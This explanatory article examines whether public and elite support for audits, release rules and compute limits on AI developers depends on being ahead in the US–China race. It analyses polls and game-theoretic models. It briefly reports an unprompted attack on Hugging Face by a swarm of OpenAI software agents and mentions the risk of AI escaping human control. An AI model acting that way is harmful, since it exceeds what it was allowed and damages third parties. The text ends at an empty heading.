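# Does support for outside oversight of AI developers depend on who is ahead?

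## What it means for support to depend on who is ahead

External oversight of an AI developer means checks on the company by someone outside it, such as an auditor or a government agency. Support for these checks can depend on competition. Some people may want them only while their own country or company leads in AI, others only if rivals accept the same rules, and others no matter who leads. This matters because the leader changes over time, and a law that passed because its supporters were ahead could lose their support once they fall behind.

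The question became a public dispute in autumn 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this was needed because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had that summer attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI signalled agreement. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

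President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (NDTV, *Trump Rejects Calls To Slow AI Development Amid Race With China*). He held to this position in November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). In one poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

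Trump rejected some kinds of oversight but not all. In September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Because a person can accept one measure and refuse another, it helps to consider support for each measure separately.

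### Audits, release rules and compute limits

In an audit, an outside body examines a developer's models or safety practices. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI) had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Amodei proposed a more intrusive form, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.

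A release rule is a condition, such as passing a safety test, that a model must meet before its developer makes it available. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill that would create a licensing regime requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

A compute limit caps the computing power that a developer may use to train or run a model. The nearest real example is a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An American can support this rule without accepting any limit on American AI developers, so support for it is weak evidence of willingness to be restrained.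 Only a measure that binds one's own side can test that willingness.

For a citizen, "own side" here means the country, and for an executive, the company. For laboratory staff it can mean either the employer or the country, and the two may rank differently. For example, an engineer at a trailing American company has an employer that is behind and a country that is ahead. The lead itself is also open to dispute. The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, counting from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, because American companies often keep their strongest models in house before releasing them. Survey respondents answer according to the lead they perceive, and few will know either figure.

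### Three conditions behind one sentence

Suppose an American voter says she would accept compulsory audits of American AI companies, but "not if China gets ahead". She could mean any of three things.

A person may back audits while the United States leads but intend to drop them if China takes the lead, which makes her support conditional on rank. Or she may think that China will get ahead because its companies escape the audits, in which case she would agree to them if China accepted the same ones. Her support is then conditional on reciprocity, which usually brings a demand for verification, meaning some way to check that the rival complies. She may also accept audits that take a few weeks and object only to audits so slow that they use up the American lead, so that her support depends on how much delay they cause.

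The three versions of this voter would part company in the following invented cases.

| Case | Condition on rank | Condition on reciprocity | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US leads by seven months, audits cost it one month of that lead, and China has no audits | Supports | Opposes | Supports |
| The US leads by seven months, audits cost it six months of that lead, and China has no audits | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
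| The US trails by seven months, audits cost it no further ground, and China has the same audits | Opposes | Supports | Supports |

Public figures rarely make clear which condition they have in mind. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" but did not want the country to "lose our edge" over China, which fits all three readings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more specific at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". His condition concerns how much regulation slows development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his phrase alongside two senators' calls to beat China. The staff petition is closer to reciprocity, since its signatories wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

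Whether a rule binds both sides is easily confused with how much ground a country loses under it, because a rule that binds both usually makes neither lose much. But a country can sometimes act alone and still lose little ground, and ChinaTalk argues that the United States may be in that position. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies held each new model back for a further six months, Chinese laboratories would be learning from models that were six months older, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power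 would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

These figures rest on thin evidence about how much distillation helps, and a reader could reasonably estimate a larger disadvantage. But they show how the two conditions differ. Someone worried about the disadvantage should be more willing to accept a rule for America alone if they find the estimate convincing, while someone who thinks it wrong for one side to carry a burden the other escapes would have no reason to change their mind.

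One person can also attach different conditions to different measures. Amodei committed Anthropic to the embedded evaluators without waiting for any other company. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states while taking seriously the difficulty of verification. He also claimed that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that he was asking the country to slow down and, at the same time, to widen its lead through chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation. The two requests are less at odds if the lead is seen as room for delay, since a country with a larger lead can slow down for longer before losing it.

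### Measuring the rank effect

The size of a condition on rank can be written as a subtraction:

rank effect = support when one's own side is ahead − support when it is behind

In one invented country, 70% of people support compulsory audits when they believe their country is ahead, and 60% do when they believe it is behind. The rank effect is 10 percentage points, and audits have majority support in both situations. In another invented country, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the rank effect is the same, but audits have majority support only when people believe their country is ahead. A report that gave only the rank effect would omit what a legislator most needs to know, which is whether a majority supports audits in each situation.

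The effect can also be negative. If 40% support a measure when ahead and 50% when behind, the rank effect is −10 points, so falling behind increases support. An effect of zero does not prove that nobody cares about rank, since 15 people in every hundred might stop supporting audits when they fall behind while another 15 start. Each figure applies to one measure and one group of people, and there is no reason to expect the same number for audits as for compute limits, or for voters as for executives.

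### Four predictions about leaders and followers

Theories of the AI race disagree about whether being ahead raises or lowers support for oversight. One prediction is that a lead makes restraint less risky. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. Pausing is safe but slow, while racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state's best choice depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of the system, and how uncertain it is that superintelligence can be built at all.

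The paper describes four patterns. When both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. When they fear defeat more, both race, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. In the third pattern, both would rather pause together, but each is afraid of pausing alone, which is the condition on reciprocity expressed mathematically. Only in the fourth, which the paper calls Subversion, do leader and follower behave differently. The leader is likely enough to win that it can pause, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

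The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it concerns states deciding on a complete pause, so it cannot predict what voters think of audits. It does suggest that rank may matter only in some circumstances and that support could be lowest when the race is close, which a simple comparison of "ahead" with "behind" would miss. It could also help explain Trump's refusal. If whoever wins AI wins everything, as The New Indian Express notes, winning is as valuable as it can be, and even a leader would accept a pause in fewer circumstances.

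A leading company has a further reason to favour restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that setting a good example on safety works to some extent for a follower but better for the leader, which "can pull others upward with more force". He is an interested party, and his critics draw a different conclusion from the same position.

Some critics predict that a leading company will want rules that keep it ahead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established company by hobbling newer ones (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, The Straits Times). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who favours regulation but distrusts self-regulation, also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Trump disagreed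 with Sacks about the economics, saying that strong rules would drive the companies that asked for them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The content of a rule is better evidence of a company's motive than the company's rank. A company with a comfortable lead should accept rules that fall hardest on itself, whereas one that wants to protect its lead should prefer rules that are cheap for a large company and expensive for a small one.

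Another prediction is that developers who are behind will support oversight that slows the leader. In March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. That pause would have kept OpenAI from advancing while others caught up. Many signatories were academics with no company in the race, so the letter doesn't prove such a motive, but it shows how a rule that applies to everyone can still benefit those who are behind.

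The last prediction is that a follower will reject anything that slows its efforts to catch up. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted experts who saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China and preserve American dominance. The same experts called for more coordination between major economies, so they objected to a slowdown on American terms, not to every common rule.

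Of the four predictions, only the one based on a follower's wish to slow the leader gives a negative rank effect. The other three give a positive one, so a survey that found more support among people who think they are ahead would not, on its own, distinguish generosity from self-protection.

### How researchers observe conditional support

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two options, such as strict safety rules or staying ahead of China. Their answers show which option they prioritize, but someone who picks "staying ahead" may be thinking of rank, reciprocity or cost. In a split-sample experiment, researchers give random groups different wording or information so they can attribute differences in the answers to that change. To measure the effect of rank, they would tell one group that its country is ahead and the other that it is behind.

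Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affects people's choices. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other features.

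Respondents in five of the countries preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with the two countries' position as the dominant AI powers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary who was ahead, and Americans and Chinese differ in far more than rank. Neither the leading country nor its closest rival showed a preference for international rules, which looks more like an effect of being in the race than of leading it.

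A petition shows who signed one fixed text. Signing suggests commitment because it can carry a risk at work, but signers are self-selected and cannot add conditions that the text leaves out. A lobbying record shows which bills a company tried to influence and sometimes what it asked for. Researchers can compare this record with the company's public statements and market position at the time. However, when a company gains or loses the lead, its products, its investors and the bills it faces usually change in the same months, which makes the effect of the lead hard to isolate.

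## The view that staying ahead comes first

When Trump refused to slow AI development in September 2026, he was following a policy that the White House had set out in July 2025 in an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan's premise was that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its aim was to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The policy research institute RAND quotes both passages in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which compares the administration's position with public opinion.

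America's AI Action Plan, which David Sacks co-wrote, argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It tells federal agencies to find regulations that needlessly hinder AI and to revise or repeal them. It also calls for the government to work with developers to test the most capable models for national-security risks, so it does not reject all outside oversight.

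Senator Ted Cruz made a similar case in May 2025, when he chaired the Senate hearing at which Altman asked for "sensible regulation". Cruz argued that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style rules would hold American developers back. Sacks later accused Amodei of regulatory capture, but that is a separate objection because it doesn't depend on competition with a foreign rival.

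Trump objected to a slowdown on the grounds that the United States should keep its lead over China. He has also said the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Concern about China is bipartisan. Pew notes that President Joe Biden also stressed keeping AI technology away from adversaries, who might use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces.

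The strongest argument for this view is that too little regulation is easier to correct than too much. The United States can tighten its rules later if it keeps its lead, but if heavy regulation causes it to fall behind, repealing the rules will not restore the lead, because China will have advanced in the meantime. With a lead of only about seven months, the United States has little time for a slow licensing process.

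This view is weakest in assuming that a country can always correct light regulation in time. A law passed after a catastrophe cannot undo it, and Amodei asked the industry to slow down partly because he feared one. The argument is also a weak objection to a two-week audit. That may help explain how Trump could reject a slowdown and sign an accord that provides for auditors in the same month.

Among people who put staying ahead first, support for oversight does not necessarily depend on rank. Trump cited American leadership as a reason to keep going, and the same reasoning would give the country even more cause to hurry if it were behind. Someone who thinks this way would oppose rules that slow development in both situations, so rank would have almost no effect. Their support would rise with the lead only if they thought some lead was large enough to give up part of it for safety. An administration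 that wants its dominance to be "unchallenged" has set that level very high.

### The relative-gains argument

Behind this position is an older idea from the study of international relations. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that when insecure states consider cooperating, they have to ask which of them will gain more, because the one that gains more may use its advantage against the other. Joseph Grieco expressed the idea as a formula in 1988. In words, it is:

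value of an agreement to a state = its own gain − k × (its rival's gain − its own gain)

The number k stands for how much the state cares about the gap. It is small between allies and large between enemies.

Suppose an agreement on AI audits would be worth 5 units to the United States and 8 to China. An American government that cares only about its own gain has a k of 0, so it values the agreement at 5 and signs. With a k of 1, it subtracts the 3-unit gap between the two countries' gains, values the agreement at 5 − 3 = 2, and still signs. With a k of 2, it subtracts twice the gap, values the agreement at 5 − 6 = −1, and turns down an agreement that would have made the United States better off.

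If both countries gain or lose the same amount, the term in brackets is zero and k makes no difference. On this formula, rivalry alone therefore gives a state no reason to refuse a rule with equal effects. The objection to equal burdens comes from the states' starting positions. A rule that slows both by the same amount tends to keep them in the same order. A country that is seven months behind and expects to draw level within two years would suffer from the delay and also lose its chance to catch up. If power depends on the gap between states, losing that chance could matter more than the delay itself. The Chinese experts who told *Global Times* that an American slowdown would preserve American dominance made much the same point.

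An equal slowdown lets the leading country keep its lead. So if the United States is ahead, the relative-gains argument gives it a good reason to refuse limits that bind it alone, but much less reason to refuse limits that slow China equally. An American who rejects equal limits too needs another reason, such as a belief that China would cheat, that the same rule would burden American companies more in practice, or that the lead has to grow. Believing that China is already ahead would also be a reason, because an equal slowdown would keep the United States in second place.

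The argument depends on how much power a lead brings. If a country could use a few months' advantage in AI to disable a rival's defences, k should be very large, but if rivals can copy most advances within the year, the gap is worth much less. The argument is also limited because some harms fall on everyone. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could damage both countries, and the formula leaves out this danger unless avoiding it counts as a gain to each side. That gain is equal for both, so k does not reduce it.

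### How much Americans value the lead

RAND tested whether the public shares the administration's priorities. In spring 2025 it asked 2,000 American adults to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Of the respondents, 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10. RAND interpreted these results as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a competition that the country must win.

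Pew's results suggest the public is less enthusiastic about staying ahead. In its survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

Much of the difference comes from which answers each organisation counted in its headline figure. Pew offered five answers in words. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists the full results as 22% "extremely important", 21% "very important", 34% "somewhat important", 13% "not too important" and 9% "not at all important". Pew's headline figure leaves out everyone who said "somewhat". RAND's includes people who chose 6, one step above the middle of the scale, and many of them might have said "somewhat" if Pew had asked them. The two surveys' results are much closer when the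 same cutoffs are used for both.

| Answers counted | RAND, spring 2025 | Pew, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest answer only | 37% (10) | 22% (extremely) |
| Two highest answers | 45% (9 or 10) | 43% (extremely or very) |
| All answers on the favourable side | 72% (6 to 10) | 77% (extremely, very or somewhat) |
| Answers on the unfavourable side | 15% (0 to 4) | 22% (not too or not at all) |

The two scales match only roughly, because no number on an 11-point scale corresponds exactly to a phrase such as "very important". RAND still found more people at the top of its scale than Pew did, perhaps partly because of the wording. RAND's highest answer mentioned the national interest, which could appeal to people who think of AI as a security matter. Pew asked how important leadership was "if at all", which makes it easier to say that it isn't important. More than a year passed between the surveys,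 so some opinions may have changed.

RAND and Pew both found that men and older people care more about the lead. In RAND's survey, people with no more than a high school diploma gave lower ratings. In Pew's, 50% of men and 36% of women called leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. The figure was 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 34% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

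A person can value the lead because of what AI will do for the country or because of what a rival might do with it, and only the second reason involves relative gains. RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and the answers were almost identical, with 72% at 6 or higher and 38% at 10. People who were more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were not clearly more concerned about China. RAND concluded that many Americans value leadership for the opportunities the technology offers, and that worry about a Chinese lead reflects broader views of China. If so, many people who want the United States in front might accept a rule that left China level, as long as the benefits still arrived. That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect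 because it comes from a correlation with familiarity and not from people's stated reasons.

RAND also wrote that the public appeared to agree that winning the race should be "a top national priority". It could not establish this from its questions, because it did not ask people to compare winning with other goals. The poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, provides a better comparison because it asked how important several goals were for the government's handling of AI. It surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

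In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that competing with China came last of six goals, though respondents could have rated every goal highly. Slightly fewer than half called it extremely or very important, close to Pew's 43% on a similar question. About half said the same of promoting innovation, as did most for growing the economy and limiting environmental harm, and about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

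CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay and Trump's reply, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive and had to do so faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Of the four surveys, this one comes closest to the administration's position, since a person can call leadership important without believing that the country must move faster than China.

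### Who people think is ahead

Two polls published in the summer of 2026 differ on which country Americans think is ahead in AI. Pew found in June that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% said the two were about equally advanced, and 33% were not sure. Public First, a British research firm, found that 51% of Americans thought their own country was leading, 24% thought China was, and 25% did not know, according to Wilkins in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*.

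A change in the race probably doesn't explain the gap, because *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported Public First's results on 15 June, a week before Pew began its survey. The answer options explain part of it. Public First's three figures add up to 100%, so it had no share for people who think the countries are level, whereas Pew offered that answer and 18% chose it. The share who were unsure was also eight points higher in Pew's survey. Even if all 18% and those eight points had gone to the United States, its share in Pew's survey would have risen only from 12% to 38%. Most of the remaining 13 points would have to come from people who name China in Pew's survey but the United States in Public First's, or from differences between the samples.

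A sample with more AI users would not close the gap either. In Pew's survey, 16% of people who use AI chatbots said the United States was more advanced, compared with 9% of those who do not, while 36% of both groups named China. The wording may matter more, since Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI, while Wilkins describes Public First's subject as AI capability and innovation. An American could associate innovation with Silicon Valley and still suspect that China as a country is more advanced. Whatever the cause, many people seem to hold their view of who is ahead loosely enough that a different question changes their answer.

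The disagreement affects any estimate of how rank influences national opinion. Suppose that people who think the United States is ahead are 10 percentage points more likely to support audits than everyone else. If their share of the population rose from Pew's 12% to Public First's 51%, total support would rise by about four points. An effect of that size could decide a close vote but would not turn broad support into broad opposition.

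Pew's figures also conflict with Epoch's finding that Chinese models trail the best American ones. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in which only 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor contrasts this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans felt that their country was ahead of Russia in space. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1965 figure is about who was ahead at the time rather than who would be ahead a decade later.

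Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which GZERO Media (2026) lists as Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. In 11 of them, more people named China as the leader than named the United States. Majorities in the other four (India, Japan, the United States and Vietnam) named the United States. Wilkins gives figures for five of the countries.

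| Country surveyed | US is ahead | China is ahead | Neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 30% |

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries. In the four countries in this table, China was the most common answer, but fewer than half of respondents chose it. The article also notes that people do not necessarily trust the country they consider most capable. That matters in countries such as Canada and France, whose citizens may care less about their own country's rank than about which of the two powers they would prefer to see ahead. The poll did not survey people in China, so it does not show whether they believe their country is leading.

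### Wanting the lead and wanting limits

These surveys show that many Americans value the lead and disagree about who has it. They do not show whether the same people would stop supporting audits, compute limits or release rules if China moved ahead. Someone could rate American leadership at 10 out of 10 and want compulsory audits whoever is ahead, perhaps because they think a serious accident would make the country lose its lead.

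Differences by party and age are consistent with the idea that people who value the lead are less willing to slow down for safety. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call the lead important, and about half of them say AI is developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. People under 30 care least about the lead and are more concerned about the pace of development than people aged 60 or over. These comparisons do not settle the matter, because party and age also affect other attitudes, including how much people trust the government to regulate anything.

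The figures on perceived rank are even harder to interpret. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think the United States is ahead, by 17% to 9%, but they express less concern about the pace of AI. Believing that one's country is ahead may not make people more willing to slow down, or it may do so but other differences between the parties are large enough to hide the effect.

The CBS News poll shows why a wish to lead is poor evidence of opposition to oversight. Its respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet they generally preferred to slow development down, though very few wanted to stop it altogether. More wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, and they tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly on their own. When people have to choose between care and speed, as in a December 2025 Fox News poll, a large majority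 chooses care.

A person could consistently hold both views that CBS News recorded. American developers could slow down and still improve their models faster than Chinese developers do, especially if the Chinese developers slowed down too. Some respondents, though, may have agreed with two attractive statements without considering whether they conflict. The answers do not show how much of the lead respondents would give up for a slower pace, or whether they would still want restrictions on American companies if China took the lead.

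## The view that the public wants safeguards even if the lead is lost

The CBS News poll did not show how much of the American lead people would give up for slower development. Some pollsters have therefore mentioned losing the lead in the question itself. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

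Swartz presents the result as an answer to Trump, Cruz and Sacks, who have all argued that regulation endangers the lead. On this view, voters want their country to be ahead but choose safety when they cannot have both. A politician who rejects audits to beat China would then be giving up something most voters want for something they want less. Support for oversight would also depend little on who is ahead, since people would keep the rules even if their country lost the lead.

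### Polls that set safety against speed

Change Research had asked a similar question a year earlier, in a survey of 2,299 registered voters from 23 to 28 March 2025. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose strict rules. The survey also found that 65% considered preserving the lead over China a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. Since the 62% and 65% add up to 127%, at least 27% of voters must have both wanted strict rules and considered the lead worth preserving.

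Gallup found a larger majority in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The wording probably increased support for rules, because "maintain" suggests keeping a protection that already exists and "data security" appeals to people who have no opinion about AI safety. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

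The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. One question, printed in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), described leaders who favoured "helping American AI companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors" and officials who worried about national-security risks. Of the respondents, 69% wanted the government to focus more on safety review and 19% more on opportunity.

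Other pollsters asked voters directly to choose between care and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, surveyed 1,033 registered voters from 19 to 22 June 2026 and found that 68% wanted the country to move "carefully", while 25% wanted it to move "quickly" so that it could lead the world.

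The smallest margin came from a survey of 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026, reported in Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026). The survey asked whether people saw a bigger risk in limited regulation of AI companies or in strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Of those surveyed, 43% chose limited regulation and 33% chose strict rules.

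| Poll | Alternative to rules or caution | Chose rules or caution | Chose the alternative | Democrats for rules or caution | Republicans for rules or caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% | 88% | 79% |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | Majority | Majority |
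| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | Moving quickly to lead the world | 68% | 25% | 73% | 62% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Fewer rules, for innovation and competitiveness | 62% | 20% | Majority | Majority |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Avoiding strict rules that might let China lead | 43% | 33% | 42% | 48% |

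People answering most of these questions are not told that rules would make the country lose its lead. The questions present speed or leadership as a benefit of the other option, so a voter can choose caution and still expect the United States to stay ahead. Napolitan's is the only question in the table that presents a Chinese lead as a possible consequence of the rules. Change Research's April 2026 question, which is not in the table, also did so.

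A survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is exposed to AI, is weaker evidence still. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the belief that America should lead China in technology. Someone can agree with both positions, so the ranking does not show which one they would give up.

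### What a forced choice can and cannot show

A forced choice is a tougher test of support for rules than a plain question, because people have to give something up to get the rules. When 62% accept strict rules "even if it slows innovation", opponents cannot easily argue that this majority overlooked the drawback.

But the result does not show whether people would answer differently if their country were already behind. Change Research gave every respondent the same scenario in April 2026, so it had no comparison group.

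The sacrifice in that question also depends on who each voter thinks is ahead, since someone who thinks China already leads gives up nothing by choosing strict rules. More Americans named China than the United States as the more advanced country in Pew Research Center's June survey, so some of the voters who accepted losing the lead may have thought it was already lost.

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 12% of adults said that the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind and 32% were unsure. Even if all of the 12% wanted to maintain safety rules, the other 68 percentage points of support must have come from the remaining 88% of adults, so at least roughly 77% of that group wanted the rules too.

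The same method caps the share who chose speed over rules among people who thought the country was falling behind. In the whole sample, 9% chose speed. Even if all of them were among the 22% who saw the country falling behind, they would make up 41% of that group, so most of the group did not choose speed. Support for rules was therefore not confined to people who thought their country was moving further ahead. This is some of the best polling evidence against the view that support for rules depends strongly on who is ahead. The evidence is limited because "falling behind" describes a direction, and a country can fall behind its earlier pace while it still leads. People who think their country is falling behind may also differ from others in ways that affect their answer.

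An older AIPI poll included a question worded as if the United States were already ahead. The institute interviewed 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, and TIME reported that 50% wanted the United States to "use its advantage" to enforce "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" that would stop all countries from developing powerful AI. Another 23% wanted the country to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

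The question's wording presented American leadership as a fact, so the 50% applies only if the United States is ahead. A person who thought China was ahead had no suitable answer, because a country without an advantage cannot use one. The restrictions would also have covered every country, so someone who would refuse limits on American companies alone could still have accepted this option.

The same poll found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. AIPI defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter who cared only about national security could choose it, so respondents did not really have to choose between safety and staying ahead of other countries.

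### How much the wording matters

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) presents this as evidence that support persists however the question is framed. The results partly justify that reading, since support exceeded opposition by at least five to two on every question. But the 19-point gap between the highest and lowest results is larger than many of the effects that researchers would hope to find if they varied who was ahead.

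The highest figure came from a choice between "regulatory guardrails" and "no regulation", which guardrails won by 78% to 8%. In the question, the guardrails would stop AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control, with no drawback mentioned. The no-regulation option came with no benefit, such as faster progress or a lead over China. AIPI says it paired each option in its forced choices with the strongest objection, but the printed wording of this question contains no objection to guardrails.

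Support was lowest, at 59% to 23%, for government testing of advanced models for national-security risks. For this question, respondents also read that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower American AI development. Those warnings may explain some of the difference, but the two questions also describe different policies, so a clean test of wording would change only the argument.

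Politics may also have affected the answers. More Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) supported government testing, and the question described work that the Trump administration was already doing with AI companies. In the same sample, 94% of Democrats disapproved of Trump, so some of them may have objected to who would run the tests.

The alternative a poll offers can matter even more than the arguments. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, and 63% of voters chose it over no regulation. When the alternative was guardrails, only 21% chose the ban. The poll described the ban almost identically both times, so a campaigner could truthfully cite either figure. AIPI staff acknowledge that the size of the majority depends on the question, and they interpret the 63% as more a rejection of having no rules than a demand for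 prohibition.

Napolitan's 43% fits this pattern. Its question offered a choice between "limited" and "strict" regulation, so people who wanted moderate rules had no obvious choice. It also mentioned a Chinese lead as a possible result of strict regulation, but did not mention bioweapons or cyberattacks as possible results of limited regulation. Almost a quarter of voters were unsure, which makes the result look further from the other polls than it is. Among those who chose a side, 57% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, compared with 90% who chose rules in Gallup's survey.

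A 57% majority is still much smaller than a 90% one, and Napolitan asked about a risk but not what people would do about it. Someone might consider weak regulation the greater danger but still oppose a strict law because they doubt the government would enforce it well. Read cautiously, the Napolitan and Change Research results suggest that more Americans choose rules than refuse them when the stated downside is a Chinese lead, but the margin can be modest.

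### Support for government audits

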